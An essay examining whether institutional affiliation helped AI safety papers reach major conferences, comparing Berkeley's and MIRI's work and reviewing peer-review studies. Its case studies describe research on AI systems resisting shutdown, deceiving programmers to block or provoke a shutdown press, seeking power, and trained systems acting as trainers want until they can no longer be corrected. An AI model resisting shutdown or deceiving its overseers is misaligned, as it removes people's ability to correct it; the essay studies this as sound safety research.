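NIPS reviewers could still find out who had written a paper if its authors had posted a preprint, as CIRL's had. In 2021, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues sent an anonymous, one-question survey to the reviewers of two double-blind conferences, asking whether they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing (*To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, 2022). At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36 per cent) said they had. At EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation, 41 of 97 (42 per cent) said the same.

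Only 16 per cent of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who did may not be typical. Rastogi and colleagues think the true share could be higher, because people who had broken the spirit of the rules might not want to say so, even anonymously. The share was perhaps lower at NIPS in 2016, which had asked reviewers not to look, whereas ICML had no clear policy in 2021.

NIPS published four reviewers' reports on CIRL. If each reviewer had an independent 36 per cent chance of searching for the paper, there was an 83 per cent chance that at least one did, so somebody on the panel quite likely knew that Russell was an author. But one reviewer who knows has a limited effect on the result. Suppose that 36 per cent of reviewers know that an author is famous and have a 35 per cent chance of recommending the paper, while the rest don't know and have a 25 per cent chance. The average chance is then about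 29 per cent, so even imperfect blinding removes well over half of the advantage.

At ICML, reviewers had already come across about 8 per cent of their assigned preprints without searching for them. The figure was 11 per cent for papers from the ten top-ranked groups of institutions and 7 per cent for the others. Reviewers can also guess who wrote a paper from its subject or references. Rastogi and colleagues cite a survey of three double-blind conferences in which 14 to 30 per cent of reviews came with a guess at the authors, and most of the guesses named at least one author correctly. In the summer of 2016, reviewers would probably have found it relatively easy to guess who wrote an anonymous paper that showed close knowledge of inverse reinforcement learning and concern about machines' goals.

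In the same study, ICML accepted papers from higher-ranked institutions more often. The correlation between rank and acceptance was 0.16 for papers that nobody had posted online and 0.11 for those available as preprints. If reviewers had been favouring names they found on the internet, the correlation should have been stronger for the preprints. The main reason is more likely that researchers at institutions that publish a lot at ICML write papers its reviewers like. Some reviewers may have recognised unposted work anyway, but that can hardly explain why the correlation was no weaker for those papers.

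Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) summarises research on conferences that hide authors' names. Hiding names reduced the advantage of prestigious authors by less than the researchers had hoped. Reviewers also disagreed with one another more, possibly because a famous name gives them a shared cue, which makes their scores more alike without making them more accurate.

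### How much one acceptance can prove

Reviewers disagree a great deal even when they know nothing about the authors. At WSDM, the scores that two blinded reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that averaging the scores of six reviewers, the usual number at NIPS in 2016, would raise the correlation to 0.71. Even then, luck would play a large part in whether a borderline paper is accepted.

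NeurIPS has twice measured how much chance affects its decisions by giving the same papers to two committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* describes the 2014 experiment, which covered about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. Authors had to respond to each committee separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee accepted it. By one estimate from that experiment, a second committee would have accepted between 38 and 64 per cent of the papers that the first accepted.

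Similarly, the larger experiment in 2021 found that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process. Beygelzimer and colleagues also think that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary. A single acceptance at a more selective conference is therefore not a more reliable sign of quality.

These results change how one should read an older, more notorious study by Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci. They took twelve psychology papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had already published them. Three editors or reviewers noticed. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went through review, often for serious flaws in method. However, the study had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names, and a journal that rejects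 most of its submissions might have rejected many of these on a second reading even with those names attached. The study therefore does not prove that prestige decides everything, though people often cite it as proof.

The same uncertainty applies to CIRL. Its acceptance is some evidence that it was better than most submissions, because papers that one committee rejects seldom succeed with another, but it is very weak evidence of why NIPS accepted the paper. Suppose a paper like CIRL had a 25 per cent chance of acceptance without Russell's name and a 35 per cent chance if everyone could see it. Someone who initially thought the name was equally likely to have this effect or none should raise the probability of an effect from 50 to 58 per cent after learning that NIPS accepted the paper. If leaky blinding made the chance of acceptance with his name 29 per cent instead of 35, the probability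 of an effect would rise only to 54 per cent.

A researcher would need about 330 papers of each kind to distinguish a 25 per cent acceptance rate from a 35 per cent one by the usual statistical standards. There are far fewer papers than that on assistance games, causal incentives and agent foundations combined, even counting unreported rejections.

A run of acceptances is better evidence than a single one that more than chance was involved, but it doesn't show that a famous name was the reason. CIRL and three related papers from Berkeley all appeared at major conferences in 2016 and 2017. If each paper had a single, independent 25 per cent chance, the probability that all four would be accepted was one in 256. If each could be submitted to up to three conferences, with the 0.58 chance of eventual success in the earlier example, the probability was about one in nine. The group may also have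 written other papers that were rejected. Still, the run suggests that its members knew how to write for these conferences, an advantage that double-blind review doesn't remove.

### Learning to write for a venue

In *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much it helps to have published in a journal before as a junior author. They used 6.1 million papers published in 386 journals between 1960 and 2012. In many sciences the last author is the senior one, so they sorted last authors into three groups. "New" authors had never published in the journal, "chaperoned" authors had published there only in a junior position, and "established" authors had already been listed last there. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who first published at NIPS as a student, would count as chaperoned the first time he was listed last on a paper there. A mathematician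 at MIRI writing a first NIPS paper alone would count as new.

The measure is the ratio of chaperoned authors to new ones, divided by the ratio expected if every paper listed its authors in random order. A value above 1 means that people tend to co-author papers in a journal before leading one there. The average was 0.73 in mathematics, 0.91 in physics, 1.01 in chemistry, 1.21 in medicine and 1.41 in biology. It was highest, at 1.68, in general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

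Sekara and colleagues attribute the pattern to knowledge that doesn't appear in the finished paper, such as how to present a result to the journal's audience, what to put in the supporting material and how to deal with editors. Russell and Dragan taught Hadfield-Menell skills of this kind. In *Nature*, the chance of becoming a last author rose from about 10 per cent after one paper as a junior author to nearly 20 per cent after four. In *Physical Review D*, a specialised physics journal, it stayed at about 25 per cent regardless of the number of junior papers. Experience with the venue seems to matter most when a paper has to interest people outside its specialty.

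NIPS in 2016 was a specialist conference that covered several fields, so a robotics paper might go to a reviewer who worked on statistics. An author had to know what such a reader would want, which perhaps makes *Nature* the better comparison. But Sekara and colleagues did not study computer science or conferences. They also had no data on rejected papers, so they could not calculate anyone's chance of acceptance. And promising students find good mentors, so some of the chaperoned authors would have succeeded without a chaperone.

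The low figure for mathematics may not be reliable, because mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so the last name on a paper is weak evidence of who was in charge. If the figure is right, mathematics journals were where MIRI could most easily have managed without an experienced co-author.

### Working among productive colleagues

Experienced colleagues might help a student by teaching skills that should last, or by providing a working environment whose benefits might be temporary. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) separated these two effects for computer science professors in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*. They followed 2,453 people from their doctorates to their first faculty jobs at the 205 US and Canadian departments that award doctorates in the subject.

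They first paired professors who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at different ones. Over the first five years in the job, the person with the more prestigious training published no more papers than the other. They then paired people with similar training and similar early records who had taken jobs at different departments. The person at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average in those five years, but published more than the other in only 57 per cent of the pairs.

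The study is only limited evidence against the view that Russell's students benefited from learning how to write. If a famous department taught lasting skills, its graduates should have gone on publishing more wherever they worked, and they didn't. But everyone in the study had won a faculty job, and so had presumably learned to publish somewhere, which means the study can't show what happens to people who never learn. It also counts papers, not the share of submissions that conferences accepted, and prestigious departments may submit more.

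Way and colleagues considered four reasons why a prestigious department might be more productive. They found little support for three, which left the possibility that such departments make it easier to work. Professors published more in larger departments and in those with more doctoral students per professor. Prestigious departments did not seem to hire people who were already much more productive, since new professors' earlier records differed only slightly between departments. Nor did they seem to keep only the productive ones, since professors left at similar rates everywhere. If these departments were more productive because they expected more papers, newcomers should have moved towards the typical output of their colleagues, but only 39 per cent did.

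Within computer science departments, how much colleagues publish doesn't seem to affect newcomers' output very much. But every professor in the sample needed papers for tenure, and MIRI's permanent researchers had no such need. The sample therefore can't show what happens without a publication incentive.

The finding about doctoral students fits CHAI better, because a professor with many students can take part in many papers, and MIRI had no doctoral programme. Way and colleagues do not claim that the link is causal, and they had no measure of how good the students were. Co-author networks may matter similarly. In *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that differences in co-authors largely explain the gap between mid-career men and women researchers in output and high-impact papers.

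### How ideas spread from prestigious departments

A sponsor at a leading university may also help an idea by training the people whom other universities hire. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied how five topics spread among the same 205 departments. In 88 of the 241 cases (37 per cent) in which a department took up a topic for the first time, it did so by hiring someone who already worked on it. Of these people, 81 per cent moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

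Some of those cases would have happened anyway, since departments are always hiring. To estimate how many, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the titles of the papers among their authors and counted again. For mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result, hiring accounted for 48 per cent of adoptions, compared with the 21 per cent expected by chance. For deep learning the figures were 35 and 34 per cent, so hiring made no visible difference. Deep learning had become so popular that existing professors took it up by themselves.

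MIT's appointment of Hadfield-Menell is the kind of hire counted in the faculty hiring data, in which just 18 departments had trained half of all the professors. Assistance games could spread through such hires because Berkeley awards doctorates and other departments hire its graduates. MIRI could produce theorems, but its researchers could be candidates for faculty jobs only if they already had a doctorate from somewhere else.

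Morgan and colleagues also simulated ideas spreading between departments like an infection. Ideas of equal quality spread faster and further if they started at a prestigious university. This result follows from the model's assumption that ideas move only when people do, whereas real ideas also spread through preprints and blog posts. Moving people is also a slow way to spread ideas, because a student takes about five years to finish and longer to have students of their own. This process therefore can't have influenced the reviewers of 2016, though it may have added a few sympathetic ones since.

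Submitting a paper may also spread its ideas, even if it is rejected. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) finds that being asked to review introduces researchers to ideas that they then pass on. A NIPS submission went to about six people who might never have opened a MIRI technical report. If the finding holds for conferences, MIRI lost some readers every time it decided that a paper was not worth submitting.

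### What carries over to safety theory

WSDM is the experimental setting most like NIPS. Both are computer science conferences with fixed deadlines and volunteer reviewers who each judge a batch of papers. Finance and orthopaedics journals work differently, and the experiments there used far more eminent authors. The effect probably has the same direction at AI conferences, since it appeared in such different fields, but probably not the same size. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* points out that controlled experiments are rare, often cover one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

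*The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review of the evidence, emphasises that small advantages can still add up over a career. A researcher who submits 20 papers, each with a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, can expect five acceptances. At 29 per cent they would expect 5.8, and at 35 per cent seven. So under double-blind review, a sponsor's name might add about one acceptance for every 20 submissions. This could matter to a student looking for a job, but it is far too little to explain why one body of theory reached the main conferences regularly and another almost never did.

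Russell could have helped in several ways, and improving the papers has the most support. Papers from well-placed institutions did better at ICML even when nobody could find them online, and experience with a venue seems to matter in most of the sciences that Sekara and colleagues studied. But neither result is specific to Russell, since Abbeel and Dragan had that experience too. Attracting students also fits the evidence, although it affects how many papers a group writes more than whether each one is accepted. Personal connections could have helped at NIPS only through the area chairs or a reviewer who recognised the paper, and the evidence that people in such positions favour those they know comes from journals.

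The evidence on respectability is the thinnest. Morgan and colleagues show that a subject can spread from one department to another through hiring, but not that a famous professor's endorsement makes reviewers think a subject is important. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same anonymous paper on AI risk before and after such an endorsement, or compare reviewers who had heard of the endorsement with reviewers who hadn't. Shah and colleagues found no visible bias towards any research area among the papers NIPS accepted in 2016. That is mildly reassuring about reviewers' fairness, but it can't show how they would have treated a subject on which hardly anyone submitted papers.

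The experiments on names also can't detect any help Russell gave by choosing the question and posing it in familiar terms, because they change only the name on a finished paper.

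## What happened when a problem or a person changed institution

Problems that several institutions studied, and researchers who moved between institutions, offer evidence of how an institution affects which problems its researchers choose and how they present them. No case isolates the institution's effect, because authors usually also changed the mathematics or added experiments. The case that comes closest is the problem of designing a machine that lets people switch it off. MIRI, DeepMind and Berkeley all published on it between 2015 and 2017.

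### The switch-off problem at MIRI

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term "corrigible" for a machine that accepts correction. Such a machine is hard to design because staying on helps a machine achieve almost any goal. They imagined a machine that receives its normal reward if nobody presses a shutdown button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that the machine has an incentive to prevent a press if the shutdown reward is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

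Suppose, for example, that the machine's task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button half the time. By deceiving them, the machine can lower the chance of a press to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but deceiving them reduces the task's worth to 9. If the machine gets nothing for shutting down, preventing a press raises its expected reward from 5 to 8.1. If it gets 20, provoking a press raises its expected reward from 15 to 18.9. If it gets 10, the same as for the task, it gains nothing from either kind of deception.

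Balanced rewards make the machine indifferent to the button, but Soares and colleagues had other conditions, such as that any new machines it built should obey the button too. They knew of no proposal that met all five conditions, and they called the problem "wide-open".

They also considered making the machine unsure of its own goal, and thought this unlikely to work. Suppose the programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The machine is uncertain only about what satisfies people, while the programmers' mistake was telling it to maximise satisfaction.

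Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a workshop on AI and ethics at the 2015 AAAI conference accepted their paper.

### The same problem at DeepMind and Berkeley

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked the narrower question of how people can interrupt a machine while it is learning without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going out to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

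Orseau and Armstrong solved the problem by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour rather than part of its task. Q-learning, a standard learning method, is then already safe to interrupt, because it values each action as if the best available action will follow. A related method, Sarsa, takes account of the action that actually follows, even a forced one, so it needs a small change to be safe to interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong also extended the result to an ideal agent that no computer could run. They assumed that people had given the robot the right reward, so they did not address the mistaken goals that worried MIRI.

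In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues returned to the idea that Soares and colleagues had dismissed. They modeled a robot that is designed to help a person but is uncertain how much the person would value a certain action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops the robot only when the action would do harm, waiting for the person to decide is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. That reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. With an error rate of e in both cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to act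 at once if the person is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a driverless car that is taking a toddler to nursery school and should not offer the child an off switch.

Researchers in Sweden and Australia soon generalised the result. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, including Everitt and Hutter, dropped the Berkeley researchers' particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. They showed that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. The project grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings that MIRI supported, so MIRI influenced university research through these meetings as well as through its own papers.

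### Carey's reply

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied to the Berkeley paper using Berkeley's own framework. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value is correct and can advise the machine. But in one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down.

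The error and the bad case coincide 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so nobody should switch on such a machine. Programming it to obey a shutdown order regardless of its beliefs would solve the problem, giving an average payoff of 0.9, because the person could ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeyed. But the machine will avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works if it can. Balancing the rewards, as MIRI had tried, doesn't reliably prevent this, because the machine will avoid the button for a gain of as little as 0.01.

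Carey concluded that Berkeley's guarantee holds only if the programmers have made no serious mistakes, which is when a shutdown button matters least. He wanted a small, separate shutdown module that would still work if the rest of the program was faulty. His objection is close to one that Soares and colleagues had made with their example about drugs, before anyone had defined CIRL. Carey turned it into a game with numbers that a Berkeley researcher could check.

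### What changed between the four papers

| Paper | Authors' institutions | Where it appeared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | MIRI, Oxford | AAAI workshop, January 2015 | Partial solutions, problem left open |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind, Oxford and MIRI | UAI, 2016 | Standard learning methods can be made safe to interrupt |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Berkeley, with one author also at OpenAI | AAAI workshop, February 2017, then IJCAI main track, 2017 | Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to allow shutdown |
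| *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | Ought, with MIRI's support | AIES, 2018 | That reason can disappear if the program has errors |

AIES is a conference on AI, ethics and society that AAAI runs with the Association for Computing Machinery. It publishes its own proceedings but covers a narrower subject than IJCAI.

Armstrong's university address cannot explain why *Safely Interruptible Agents* reached UAI and *Corrigibility* did not, because he co-wrote both from the same post at Oxford. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) also describes him as a MIRI research associate. Institutions may still have mattered, since the paper in the table with the most MIRI staff among its authors got no further than a workshop, and DeepMind may have helped *Safely Interruptible Agents* by employing Orseau. But the two papers also differ in content. *Safely Interruptible Agents* offers a solution for two learning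 methods that every specialist in the area knows, whereas *Corrigibility* presents a new problem in unfamiliar terms, which its authors admitted they could not solve.

*The Off-Switch Game*, from Berkeley, shows more clearly what a publication incentive can do. A poster on the subject appeared at a NIPS workshop in December 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the paper at an AAAI workshop the following February and published it in IJCAI's main track later that year. Nobody seems to have turned *Corrigibility* into a conference paper in the same way. Work presented at a workshop with few formal obligations can go on to a conference or stop there, and the authors at Berkeley and MIRI had different reasons for continuing.

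Carey's paper is the hardest of the four to explain by institution. He was the only author, he had no doctorate and wasn't studying for one, and his address on the paper was Ought, a small research nonprofit. Carey acknowledged MIRI's support in the 2017 preprint, and MIRI's *New paper* describes him as its assistant research fellow. Assistant fellows held temporary posts, so he did have a reason to want publications. Even so, someone on MIRI's side of the argument, with no professor to guide him, got a criticism of Russell's group into conference proceedings. It probably helped that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already introduced the game he was criticising. Carey's CV also lists a talk on the paper at CHAI in 2018, so the group he criticised was willing to listen.

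### From learned optimization to goal misgeneralization

A second problem moved from a MIRI-supported preprint to one of the largest conferences in the field. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if training produces a system with its own goal. They called such a system a "mesa-optimizer", meaning one that searches internally through possible plans for those that best meet some objective. The person who designed a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do it.

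A trained system's goal could differ from the one its trainers rewarded. If every door in the training mazes is red, a program that learns to reach doors will behave the same as one that learns to reach red things. The two will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a system that understands its training well enough to behave as its trainers want until they can no longer correct it.

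The preprint contains definitions and arguments but no experiments. Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, told AXRP that one aim had been to "define a lot of things and create a lot of terminology". The interviewer thanked him for including a glossary, which is unusual in a machine learning paper. A conference reviewer with a few hours to read a seven- or eight-page paper might have been less receptive to so many new terms.

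*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated part of the problem in video games, and ICML published it in its main proceedings. In one game, a program learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common. In another test, a program that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

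The project was as much a product of the safety community as of academia. The ideas for two of the experiments came from Alignment Forum posts, one of them by Hubinger. Four of the authors met through AI Safety Camp, which brings people together for research projects outside universities, and the camp and Open Philanthropy funded the work. Three of those four listed university affiliations, at Cambridge, Tübingen and Edinburgh.

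David Krueger, then at Cambridge, joined after the team of four had done most of the experiments and posted a preprint. He suggested a formal definition and a further experiment, and Langosco and colleagues credit him with major contributions to the writing. Krueger later urged other safety researchers to seek this kind of help. It resembles what Russell and Dragan did for Hadfield-Menell, although Krueger was a much less famous sponsor. ICML's website lists an earlier version, by Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so the work gained at least one form of acceptance without him.

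The subject also changed before it reached ICML. Hubinger had told AXRP that behaviour during training cannot show whether a system has an internal goal or only a collection of useful habits, so researchers would have to look at its internal workings. Langosco and colleagues avoided that question. Following earlier work by Orseau, they asked whether the pursuit of some goal explains a program's behaviour better than an arbitrary rule does. In a small grid world, their test put the probability of being goal-directed at more than 99.9 per cent for a program that reliably went to the wrong square and about 7 per cent for one that got stuck. They wrote that their work did not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, and presented it as part of the familiar problem of programs that fail in new conditions.

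ICML therefore accepted a more testable and less ambitious version of the idea. The move to universities, the new framing and the experiments came at about the same time, and no version has only one of these changes. A later case suggests that new experiments were not always necessary. In 2024, ICLR published a position paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, at OpenAI, Berkeley and Oxford, which argued that future systems could learn misaligned goals and act deceptively. By then, however, there was experimental evidence to review, and many more machine learning researchers had heard of the problem.

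Chris van Merwijk, one of the preprint's authors, also reached a main track by changing subject, jointly leading a paper with Carey and Everitt that AAAI accepted for 2022, according to ML Anthology. The paper establishes when an observation can improve a decision in a certain class of causal diagrams. This question has a definite answer that a reviewer can check.

### MIRI's accepted papers

MIRI's papers had different kinds of co-author, so we can compare them within a single institution. If acceptance depended on having an author with a university address, all of MIRI's accepted papers should have had one.

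Ramana Kumar was at Cambridge when he and Fallenstein wrote their paper about programs that verify their successors, which the conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) published in 2015. Jan Leike was finishing his doctorate under Hutter when he wrote a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein for UAI 2016, and he had become a research fellow at FHI by the time of the conference.

That paper solved a problem about players who learn to predict each other. Suppose each player considers only simple strategies for the other. The best response to that uncertainty may be too complicated to be among them, so each player assigns zero probability to the other's true strategy and never learns it. Game theorists say the players' beliefs lack "a grain of truth". As MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains, earlier researchers had solved this only for small sets of strategies. Leike,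 Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to uncertainty over the set.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow, having already predicted where the man will be. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Under causal decision theory, he should stay if he plans to flee, because he should then expect Death in Aleppo, and he should flee if he plans to stay. Under functional decision theory, which Soares and Yudkowsky developed at MIRI, he should treat his choice as also determining what Death predicted. Death will find him either way, so he should stay and save the cost of the journey.

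A journal rejected a longer defence of the same theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote without Levinstein. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed it, wrote in 2018 that he had recommended major revisions. The paper had already gone through one round of review, and the editors turned it down. Schwarz wanted to explain why the theory had trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers and, separately, why he thought it was wrong. The two papers differed in argument as well as authorship, but Levinstein, as a trained philosopher, probably knew which objections referees would raise.

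| MIRI paper | Venue | Author from a university |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | ITP, 2015 | Kumar, Cambridge |
| Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein | UAI, 2016 | Leike, Australian National University and Oxford |
| Orseau and Armstrong | UAI, 2016 | Armstrong, Oxford |
| *Logical Induction*, short version | TARK, 2017 | No outside co-author |
| Carey | AIES, 2018 | None |
| Levinstein and Soares | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Levinstein, Illinois |

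TARK accepted the short version of *Logical Induction*, which is strong evidence against the view that acceptance depends only on where the authors work. All five authors had worked on it as part of MIRI's own programme, and no senior academic joined them for the TARK version. They were not completely separate from universities, because Andrew Critch moved to CHAI at about that time. But the logicians, economists and philosophers who accepted the paper study reasoning, so they could judge the theorem on its merits.

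Both UAI papers in the table had an author from outside MIRI's staff. UAI is the largest AI conference listed, and none of the six papers appeared at NIPS, ICML or AAAI's main track. MIRI's own researchers could satisfy specialists in a small field without outside help, but it is unclear whether they could have satisfied a broader audience, because few of their submissions to such conferences are on record.

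Outside co-authors also contributed expertise as well as an institutional affiliation. Kumar knew the proof-checking software, Leike knew Hutter's theory of ideal agents, and Levinstein knew the philosophical literature. Outside researchers may also have agreed to collaborate only on MIRI's most promising ideas. A university author did not guarantee a conference paper, as *Corrigibility* shows.

### Carey and Turner

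Before his doctorate, Carey had one conference paper, the AIES reply to Berkeley, and two workshop papers, one at ICLR in 2019 and one at AAAI in 2020. The ICLR paper was about quantilizers, machines that settle for a good action instead of searching for the best one. Taylor had proposed them in an AAAI workshop paper while she was at MIRI. From 2021 to 2024, Carey co-wrote eight conference and journal papers, including four in AAAI's main track.

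The larger change for Carey was starting to work with Everitt on causal diagrams. Everitt co-wrote seven of the eight papers. Carey's doctorate seems a weaker explanation because his location hardly changed. He was a research fellow at FHI from November 2018 to July 2022, so he wrote the workshop papers and most of the AAAI papers at the same institute. AAAI's deadline for the 2021 conference also fell in September 2020, just before the academic year in which he probably began his degree.

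Carey also returned to the switch-off problem. His 2018 AIES paper gave examples in which a shutdown button fails, and his 2023 UAI paper with Everitt gives conditions under which one works. The later paper had a more experienced co-author, a formal language that other researchers had been using for several years, and a positive theorem. Any of these differences could explain why it reached a broader conference, as could Carey's enrolment at Oxford.

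Alex Turner changed where he published more than he changed institution. He was a doctoral student at Oregon State University while he developed his ideas about power-seeking in posts on LessWrong. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which he wrote with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and his supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli.

The main idea is that most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its designers assign rewards to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so in three cases out of four the machine does better by staying on. Turner and his co-authors proved a general version for decision problems with this kind of symmetry.

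MIRI had studied almost the same question. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* at an AAAI workshop in 2016. They modelled a universe made up of separate regions and showed when a machine would strip a region of resources even if it did not care what happened there. Turner's version used the Markov decision processes that reinforcement learning researchers routinely use, and it came five years later, when the subject was better known. He also had a thesis to write and a supervisor with long experience of such conferences. His case is consistent with the incentive explanation, but it would look the same if the familiar mathematics were the main reason for the paper's acceptance.

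### MIRI's subjects in universities

In most of these cases, the version that appeared at a larger conference used concepts its reviewers already knew, and it usually offered a solution or a demonstration. Institutions may have helped by employing people who knew how to write that version. If familiar concepts matter more than institutional affiliation, university researchers who keep MIRI's original framing should also have difficulty getting their papers into larger conferences.

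The switch-off problem provides little evidence about what happens when a problem changes institution, because later researchers mostly adopted Berkeley's framing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the problem to cases in which the person and the robot each see only part of the situation. The robot may then do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. The paper cites Carey's reply and an article about a related objection, published on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained many of MIRI's ideas. Informal writing can therefore influence research papers, though this may take years.

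*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with another weakness of robots that learn by watching efficient behaviour, which is that the same action can be best for two different goals. Suppose people who want coffee always fetch a mug, while people who want tea fetch a mug half the time and a teacup half the time. A robot that starts with even odds and sees someone fetch a mug can be only two-thirds sure that they want coffee, however efficient they are. The paper is about assistance games, and its title uses "corrigible", a word MIRI introduced to the field in a workshop paper.

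Some researchers have taken agent foundations to theorists without turning it into a problem about robots and owners. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, presented a method for learning to avoid irreversible mistakes at an ICLR workshop in 2019. In 2025 the Conference on Learning Theory accepted a paper by Alexander Appel and Kosoy on how a learner can do well in the worst case when it knows only a range of possible probabilities. The problem comes from agent foundations, where a reasoner is usually too small to model the world exactly. They proved a bound on the learner's losses, the usual kind of result at that conference.

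Decision theory is a more direct test, because researchers outside MIRI took up its own subject. In a 2023 preprint, MacDermott and Belardinelli of Imperial College London and Everitt of DeepMind added a node to the causal diagram to represent the rule an agent follows, separate from the node for its action. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that considers changing only its action takes both boxes, while one that considers changing its rule takes only the closed box.

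This preprint had not reached a conference by April 2025, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by the same three people and James Fox, had appeared at NeurIPS. The two papers shared a senior co-author, and their institutions and use of causal diagrams were much the same. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers a measurement that other researchers can apply to trained systems, while the preprint classifies theories that mainly interest philosophers. Still, the authors may never have submitted the preprint to a conference.
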